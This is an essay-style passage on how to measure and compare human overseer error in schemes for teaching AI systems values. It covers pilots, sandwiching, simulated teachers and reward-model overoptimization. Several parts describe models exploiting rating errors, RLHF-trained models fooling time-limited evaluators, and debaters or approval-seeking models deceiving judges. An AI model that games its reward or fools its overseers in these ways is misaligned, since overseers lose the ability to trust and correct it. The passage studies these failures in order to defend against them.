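Designers can run a pilot to measure overseer error instead of relying on an analyst's guess. They give overseers cases whose answers the designers already know, ask for feedback in the format the scheme will use, and count the mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training study did this with a delivery game.

The total error rate doesn't show why people made mistakes. Among the people who learned to judge paths by regret, about a quarter of choices broke the rule. Those people may have disliked the rule, forgotten it or got the arithmetic wrong. A designer needs to know the reason, because clearer instructions help people who aren't following the procedure, while more time or information helps people who follow it but judge wrongly.

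Varying the cases is a better way to find out why people chose an answer than asking them. Their explanations are unreliable, given how readily Wu's participants justified choices they hadn't made. Suppose a pilot includes 100 clips for which an encouraging teacher and a strict scorer would give the same mark, and 100 equally difficult clips for which they would differ. If overseers get 6 wrong in the first set and 26 in the second, habit probably accounts for the extra 20, while the 6 are more likely to be ordinary misjudgements. The designers could also ask a separate factual question about each clip, such as whether the robot touched the carpet. An owner who knows that it did and still gives a 4 hasn't overlooked the damage.

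To test van Merwijk's claim, the pilot also needs a second group that judges the same cases in a natural format, such as reacting aloud. An error rate of 26 per cent with scores would be weak evidence against scores if free reactions misled the algorithm 40 per cent of the time. The researchers would have to choose an algorithm to interpret each kind of feedback, and a bad choice could make either format look worse than it is.

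Cases with known answers are easy to find in games and arithmetic but much harder for values. Irving and Askell, in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggest gambles as a middle ground. For example, people could choose between $2 for certain and a gamble worth $2.20 on average, which pays $1 with 40 per cent probability and $3 otherwise. Erev and colleagues devised a family of gambles that reproduces 14 known biases and can generate new examples automatically, so a pilot could test one bias at a time. However, a simple gamble would be a poor test of debate, because the honest debater could settle the question with one calculation.

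Another option is to plant errors in the work that overseers review. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs into code, so they knew which bugs a reviewer should find. Language models caught substantially more of them than paid human reviewers did. But planted bugs may differ from the ones a trained system would produce, particularly if training has favoured bugs that reviewers miss.

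A good result on one subject may not carry over to another, since a judge who assesses arguments about physics well might do poorly with arguments about medicine. Irving and Askell list this among the questions that experiments would have to answer. Methods of selecting good judges have a similar limit, because researchers can verify them only where they know the right answers.

### Using experts to check non-experts

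For some tasks, the overseers don't know the right answer but other people do. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Ajeya Cotra, 2021) proposed using such tasks, an approach now known as sandwiching. The name refers to the AI system's position between the non-experts who supervise it, who know less about the task, and the experts who check the result, who know more. For example, people with no medical training could use some scheme to teach a model to give medical advice, and doctors could then judge the advice. The non-experts aren't allowed to consult the doctors during training, because the aim is to find out what the scheme achieves without them.

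Bowman and colleagues (2022) tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People answered difficult multiple-choice questions with help from an unreliable chatbot, and the researchers checked their answers against the known ones. The participants did substantially better with the chatbot than without it, and better than the chatbot alone. This shows that people can get useful information from a model they can't fully trust. But the researchers didn't train the chatbot on the participants' judgements, so the study doesn't show that people could safely train such a model.

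A more recent test involved questions on which people have strong convictions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. People who read a debate between two AI systems judged about 10 per cent more accurately than those who consulted a single AI adviser. The benefit was smaller for the sceptics, so a pilot that recruited only people with mainstream beliefs would have overstated it.

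Sandwiching measures the whole process, including the ways overseers and algorithms compensate for each other's mistakes. But it requires experts who are right. If doctors and patients share a mistaken belief, the check will miss it. On moral questions, people may not agree on who the experts are. Also, a scheme that lets a layperson supervise a model with a junior doctor's knowledge might not let a doctor supervise a model that knows more than any doctor.

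### Simulating the overseer

A simulation can repeat a full training run with a hundred different kinds of overseer more easily than a pilot or a sandwiching test can. The designers choose the true reward function, write a program that gives imperfect feedback based on it, train a learner on that feedback, and measure how much true reward the learner earns.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, turned this into a standard test for algorithms that learn from comparisons. Their simulated teacher compares two clips of *H* steps each and prefers clip *i* to clip *j* with probability

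$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i\big)}{\exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^i\big) + \exp\big(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t}\, r_t^j\big)}$$

This model adds two parameters to the summed-reward model. β again measures how reliably the teacher picks the better option. When γ is below 1, the teacher gives less weight to the start of a clip than to the end. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps before the end counts for 35 per cent of its value, so the teacher would prefer a clip that earns 2 at the end to one that earns 3 ten steps earlier.

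Lee and colleagues started with a perfect teacher and gave it one flaw or habit at a time.

| Simulated teacher | What it does |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with more reward |
| Noisy | Chooses by the formula with β at 1, so it errs most on close comparisons |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10 per cent of its answers at random |
| Short-sighted | Uses a γ of 0.9 |
| Skipping | Refuses to answer if neither clip is good enough |
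| Tying | Calls two clips equal if their rewards are close |

They tested two leading algorithms on two simulated walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs of each. They divided the learner's score by the score of a learner that received the true reward, so a result of 1 means that the learner did as well with comparisons as with the true reward. Both algorithms did fairly well when the teacher's answers were correct, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken teachers. On harder tasks, such as making a four-legged robot walk, teachers that could skip a question or declare a tie were more useful than the oracle, which always answered correctly but had to choose every time. Forcing people to choose may therefore make their feedback less useful, even when they never choose wrongly.

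Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call B-Pref a promising step but object that its errors are based on neither research into cognitive biases nor data from people. They argue that a realistic model would have to vary by person, by setting and over time. B-Pref's mistaken teacher reverses each answer independently of the others, whereas a biased person repeats the same mistake. B-Pref also has no teacher that praises effort or grades more strictly as the learner improves, although there is relatively good evidence that people do both.

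Later researchers have reused these teachers. *RIME* (2024), which presents a method for coping with noisy preferences, uses several of them. Its tying teacher does adapt to the learner in one respect. It calls two clips equal if their rewards differ by less than

$$\delta = 0.1 \times \frac{H}{T} \times R_{\text{avg}}$$

where *T* is the length of a whole episode and *R*<sub>avg</sub> is the learner's current average score. For clips of 50 steps from an episode of 1,000, the threshold is 2 when the learner averages 400 and 4 when it averages 800. This teacher notices fewer differences as the learner improves, but it never turns against behaviour that it used to praise, as MacGlashan and colleagues' participants did.

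For chatbots, language models can serve as the simulated overseers. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois et al., 2023) used several differently prompted models and reversed a quarter of their answers at random. Chatbots trained hard on this feedback eventually got worse, as did chatbots trained on feedback from people. A single, more consistent simulated rater did not produce this decline, so a simulation whose overseer is too consistent can make a scheme look safer than it is. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* extends simulation from comparisons to six kinds of feedback, but its simulated overseers still make only the errors that their designers anticipated.

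### Why a low average error is not enough

All these methods can produce an average error rate. But training pushes a system towards any bad answers that overseers overrate, just as it can teach a debater which arguments fool the judge.

Suppose a chatbot can give 10,000 answers to a question. Overseers rate 9,990 of them correctly on a scale from 0 to 10. The other ten are worthless but so persuasive that overseers would give them 12 if they could. The average error is only 0.012 points. Now suppose the chatbot generates some answers at random and gives the one overseers would rate highest.

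| Answers generated | Chance that the chatbot gives a worthless, persuasive answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | More than 99.9% |

The overseers are equally accurate in every row. The only difference is how hard the chatbot searches for an answer they like.

If the largest error were small, a thorough search would do little harm. Write *U* for an answer's true value and *R* for its rating, and suppose that no rating is ever wrong by more than ε. If *a* is the answer with the highest rating and *b* is the one that is really best, then

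$$U(a) \ge R(a) - \varepsilon \ge R(b) - \varepsilon \ge U(b) - 2\varepsilon$$

The chatbot's answer is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one, however many answers it considers. A small average error does not guarantee this.

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a dialogue about a claim by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes the same distinction. One participant asks why a slightly wrong reward model should be catastrophic. The other answers that an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes wildly wrong. Misjudging how bad an answer is may not matter, though, if overseers still rate it too low for the system to choose it.

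The sceptical participant replies that training also rewards much genuinely good behaviour, which should discourage extreme plans to deceive the overseer. They add that a large and varied enough set of examples might specify everything that matters about a concept such as happiness. The other participant accepts that the system would probably learn the concept, but expects it to pursue high ratings instead. Collecting all the ratings before training wouldn't solve this, because the system could still learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The exchange includes no experiments.

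Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) did test the effect of optimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. One reward model played the part of the human overseer. They trained a second on its judgements, then selected answers that the second model scored highly. The second model's scores kept rising, while the first model's scores rose and then fell. When they generated *n* answers and kept the best, the first model's score roughly followed

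$$d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

where α and β are constants fitted to the results. The score peaks when *d* is α/2β, and selecting harder after that makes the answers worse. Going from 10 answers to 1,000 only about doubles *d*, from 1.2 to 2.4, so a designer who tried a few dozen answers might stop before the decline began. Since the simulated overseer was by definition always right, all the harm came from the second model's imperfect copy of it. Mistakes by a real overseer would be an additional problem.

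Overseers' error rates can also rise during training. In a study by Wen and colleagues, time-limited evaluators were about 24 percentage points more likely to approve a wrong answer to reading questions after the model went through RLHF, and about 18 points more likely for programming tasks. A pilot that used the model's answers from before RLHF would have underestimated both error rates.

Designers should measure overseer error again as training proceeds, using answers the system gives at that point, and have experts check the highest-rated ones first. Random checks are inefficient for finding rare problems. If one answer in 1,000 fools the overseers, it takes about 3,000 random checks for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one. People or AI systems that search for such answers might find them much sooner, as Christiano expected when he estimated how many attacks a small team could find.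 Even if they find none, the overseers may still have weaknesses that a more capable system could find.

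## How much should unnaturalness count when proposals are compared?

Van Merwijk asked people to be warier of a value learning proposal the more unnatural it is, but didn't say how much warier. This could mean that unnatural schemes deserve a standing penalty, or that unnaturalness is only a rough indicator of error, to be used until somebody measures the error itself. Some researchers deliberately design unnatural schemes because they want to avoid ordinary habits.

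### Unnaturalness as a reason for caution

The argument for a standing penalty on unnaturalness is that if nobody knows which parts of ordinary teaching carry the information about what is good, a designer who changes several parts at once can't tell what information she has lost.

However, ordinary teaching is known to work only on human pupils. A scheme that teaches a machine the way people teach children still changes the learner, and van Merwijk conceded that machines may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. This weakens the case for penalizing unnatural feedback but doesn't remove it, because a feedback format that loses information does so for any learner.

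Caution also has drawbacks. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, points out that doing nothing is quite safe but as unacceptable as an unsafe proposal, because it doesn't change what would have happened anyway. Rejecting every unfamiliar scheme would have a similar result if the familiar ones can't be used to supervise difficult work. It seems better to use unnaturalness to decide how much testing a scheme needs before anyone relies on it.

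### Unnaturalness as a stand-in for error

Van Merwijk described the feeling of naturalness as a proxy for how well a format suits people. Irving and Askell's plan to test human judges implies a similar view, since there would be little need for experiments if familiarity were enough to judge a format. On this view, unnaturalness should count for less as researchers measure how well each format suits people.

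A calculation with invented numbers shows how much less. Suppose that a designer's general suspicion of unnatural schemes is worth as much as having seen 2 errors in 20 cases, and that her opinion of natural schemes is worth 1 error in 20. She then runs a pilot of each scheme and estimates its error rate as

$$\frac{\text{errors assumed beforehand} + \text{errors in the pilot}}{\text{cases assumed beforehand} + \text{cases in the pilot}}$$

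Before the pilots, she estimates that overseers' error rate will be 10 per cent under the unnatural scheme and 5 per cent under the natural one. If overseers then make 12 errors in 400 cases under each scheme, her estimates become 3.3 and 3.1 per cent, so her original suspicion of the unnatural scheme makes almost no difference.

This works only if the pilot's cases resemble the ones that overseers will face later. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains why they might not. It considers a guarantee for debate that depends on people answering wrongly no more than a small fraction ε of the time, but that fraction depends on which questions they are asked. People might do well on the questions they normally receive, while trained debaters send them strange questions that they mostly get wrong. If only 20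 of the designer's 400 cases resembled those strange questions, and overseers got one of the 20 wrong under each scheme, her estimates would be 7.5 and 5 per cent, restoring half of the original gap.

A commenter on the post asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the important questions have no known answers. One respondent suggested giving some questions to teams with more time and expertise, or raising ε, and with it the protection against errors, until the system stops making progress and then lowering it a little. The respondent admitted that this isn't a great solution. Its obvious weakness is that the safety margin depends on how much protection developers can add without stopping progress. For questions that no better-informed team can check, suspicion of an unfamiliar format may never become redundant.

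### Unnaturalness as a merit

Most people think exams are marked more fairly when the examiner can't see the names, even though she would normally have that information. Several oversight schemes likewise change the judging task to get better judgements. Scalable oversight is the supervision of work that people can't efficiently judge for themselves, and UK AISI describes it as reducing hard problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Irving and Askell hoped that a debate would expose an argument that depended on a job applicant's name. Hubinger gives a more practical example, reward modelling, which asks people for feedback instead of demonstrations. He thinks feedback could be much more reliable and easier to obtain.

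If a habit causes an error in people's feedback, keeping the habit doesn't protect against that error. But a designer who claims that an unnatural scheme avoids such an error should say which error it removes and show that it doesn't introduce a worse one, because otherwise the same claim could justify any strange procedure.

Some of the evidence that such procedures work is also weaker than it looked. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show simple oversight protocols were effective. It reports that the human evaluators knew things the models didn't, and that this probably contributed to the good results. People will lose this advantage as models become more capable. Anyone comparing schemes should therefore check whether a format helped its overseers or whether the overseers already knew enough to do well without it.

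### A comparison of two invented schemes

Ranking two schemes by error rate alone can put them in the wrong order. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that raters answer two-choice questions. In scheme A, which is unnatural, each rater is wrong 7 per cent of the time, independently of the others. In scheme B, which is natural, each rater is wrong only 3 per cent of the time, but they are all wrong about the same questions.

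With one rater per question, B is better. With five raters and a majority vote, A gives a wrong answer only when at least three of its raters are wrong:

$$10(0.07)^3(0.93)^2 + 5(0.07)^4(0.93) + (0.07)^5 \approx 0.003$$

That is an error rate of about 0.3 per cent, a tenth of B's. B's raters all give the same answer, so adding more raters does not change B's error rate.

| Scheme and kind of error | One rater | Majority of three | Majority of five |
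|---|---|---|---|
| A, all errors independent | 7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| A, half of each rater's errors shared | 7% | 3.9% | 3.5% |
| A, all errors shared | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| B, all errors shared | 3% | 3% | 3% |

If A's raters also share all their errors, the ranking reverses again, and A is more than twice as bad as B however many people vote. With five raters, A loses its lead once about 42 per cent of its errors are shared.

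If unnatural schemes fail for the reason van Merwijk gives, having raters vote is unlikely to fix them, because errors that come from habit are likely to be shared. When one rater misreads a number, the others can outvote her. But if people praise a weak learner because that is how they normally teach, many of them will praise the same clips. Natural feedback can have shared flaws too, such as a liking for flattery.

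AISI proposes handling shared errors by relying on different questions. In its modified debate, one system, Alice, argues that a statement is true, and another, Bob, tries to refute her. Bob may reject up to a fraction ε of the human answers and replace them with whatever he likes, so Alice can win only if her argument would survive that many errors, wherever they are. This result assumes that the debaters have unlimited ability. A commenter suspected that Alice would often lose when she was right, because the few answers that matter to her argument could be a tiny fraction of all possible questions, and Bob could reject exactly those.

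Five raters also cost five times as much as one. A budget for 10,000 judgements would produce 2,000 labelled examples under scheme A and 10,000 under scheme B. A developer might prefer the larger set, even if it has more errors.

### Unnaturalness beside the other criteria

Hubinger compares his eleven proposals on four criteria, none of which is naturalness. Outer alignment is whether people would like a system that pursued its training objective, and inner alignment is whether training will produce a system that pursues that objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) later calls the other two implementation competitiveness and performance competitiveness.

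| Criterion | What it asks | Where the overseer matters |
|---|---|---|
| Outer alignment | Is the training objective a good one? | Her answers, ratings or verdicts have to favour good behaviour |
| Inner alignment | Does the trained system pursue that objective? | She may have to inspect the system for signs of deception |
| Training competitiveness | Can a team that is ahead of its rivals afford the method without losing its lead? | Her time limits how much training data there is |
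| Performance competitiveness | Can the finished system do the work that people want from advanced AI? | A system that copies her procedure may lack abilities the procedure leaves out, such as flashes of insight |

Most of van Merwijk's worries fall under outer alignment. Hubinger says that the safety of one form of amplification is likely to depend heavily on who takes part and how they behave, and that debate depends partly on how good the judges are. A reviewer who has already marked a scheme down because its judges make mistakes would count the same fault twice by marking it down again because the judges' job is unnatural.

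Good feedback doesn't guarantee inner alignment. A commenter on *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* describes the two alignment problems as choosing the target and hitting it, and gives evolution as an example of missing it. Natural selection favoured passing on genes, but it produced people who pursue other things. Similarly, overseers could give perfect feedback in the most natural format and still produce a machine with different goals from the ones they intended. Van Merwijk co-wrote a 2019 paper on this problem with Hubinger and three others.

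More natural feedback can also be less safe. Hubinger compares two forms of amplification. In the usual form, a model learns to imitate the answers that a person gives with its help. In the other, the model learns to win the approval of the person and her AI assistant. Approving or disapproving of an answer is arguably the more familiar task for people, but Hubinger finds the approval version harder to vouch for because it directly rewards a model for fooling the person. If the imitation version worked perfectly, it would behave like a huge tree of people consulting one another, which is at least easier to think about. The approval version might be more capable, since it could offer good ideas that no person would have had.

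Unnaturalness hardly matters for proposals that don't use human feedback to teach values, such as "STEM AI". This proposal would train a system only on abstract science, engineering and mathematics problems, partly so that it never learns enough about people to trick them. Hubinger worries that it may be too limited and that it can't help researchers align later systems.

Unnaturalness is most useful as evidence of how well a proposal meets the existing criteria, mainly outer alignment. It deserves some weight when nobody has tested the overseers, and much less after a pilot has tested them on realistic cases.

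### Crediting only the version proposed

A scheme's name often covers several versions, and reviewers can give one version credit that belongs to another. Saunders warns that someone might like high-bandwidth amplification because it seems understandable, and then also count Christiano's confidence in its favour. But Christiano thought the low-bandwidth version was most likely to work, so they may be overconfident. Saunders's rule is to decide which version is under discussion and count only the considerations that apply to it.

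The rule is just as useful for natural schemes. Van Merwijk's household robots learn from people's ordinary annoyance in the room where something went wrong. A company that collects thumbs-up clicks can't claim the advantages of that feedback merely because its users are ordinary people reacting to real answers. Similarly, scheme A's developer can't claim an error rate of 0.3 per cent if it intends to pay for only one rater.

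Reviewers should also check that the schemes they compare are meant to achieve the same thing. Saunders stresses that Christiano aims only for a system as capable as some known but unaligned alternative, and does not claim that it would never do anything catastrophic. It would be unfair to compare this system with an imagined robot that has fully absorbed human values.

### How much feedback still comes from people

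People who compare schemes usually assume that humans supply most of the judgements. Developers now also use AI graders, written principles and rewards based on automated checks, such as whether code passes its tests.

In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that its training methods included RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model does the judging. It also used data from labelling services, paid contractors and users who had agreed to share theirs. The account of training in the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 no longer names the two methods, though this doesn't show that Anthropic has stopped using them. Anthropic instead writes that it trained the model to behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document that sets out how the company wants its models to think and act. Hired workers still choose between answers,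 evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi found no meaningful change in the training summary for a later model.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 lists preference data, user feedback from thumbs and feedback buttons, and AI-generated data, but gives no share for any of them. In its system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI mentions data from users, human trainers and researchers, and says it trains its reasoning models through reinforcement learning. People still give feedback at both companies, but these descriptions don't show whether people supply most of the feedback or very little of it.

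A simple count of judgements could be misleading. Suppose that people made 100,000 comparisons and an AI grader made 10 million. People would have supplied about 1 per cent of the total, but if the grader was following a document that people wrote, their influence would be much greater.

Anthropic's constitution has this kind of influence. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude uses the constitution's principles to critique and revise its own answers during training. Anthropic says Claude also uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that the document is the "final authority" on how Claude should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists several Claude models as contributors, so even the standard isn't purely human work.

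Writing a constitution for an AI is unnatural in the same way as writing a rubric, but it has become more natural in one respect. Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, while the new one explains the reasons behind its principles, as an adult might when teaching an older child. Its writers also have more time than a rater with a quota, and outsiders can read the result.

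But a grader can repeat the same mistake across many comparisons, whereas a rater who misjudges one comparison affects only that one. If a badly worded passage led a grader to the wrong verdict in 2 per cent of 10 million comparisons, it would produce 200,000 errors, all in the same direction. Adding four more copies of the grader would help no more than adding raters to scheme B. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that the outputs of AI systems doing safety research may similarly be more correlated than people's, because the systems share weights, data and training. According to the forum version, existing oversight methods such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence.

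Checkable rewards have the same weakness. A computer can check whether a program passed its tests, but someone still had to decide what to test. If the tests ignore security, training can consistently reward insecure code.

The errors that matter most may therefore come from the people who write and audit the standards. An auditor who only checks that the grader followed the standards will approve every faithful application of a bad passage. One way to catch such passages would be to show the answers the grader rated highest to people who haven't read the standards, and ask them to react in their own words. If many of them disliked the same kind of answer, the writers would know which passage to recheck.
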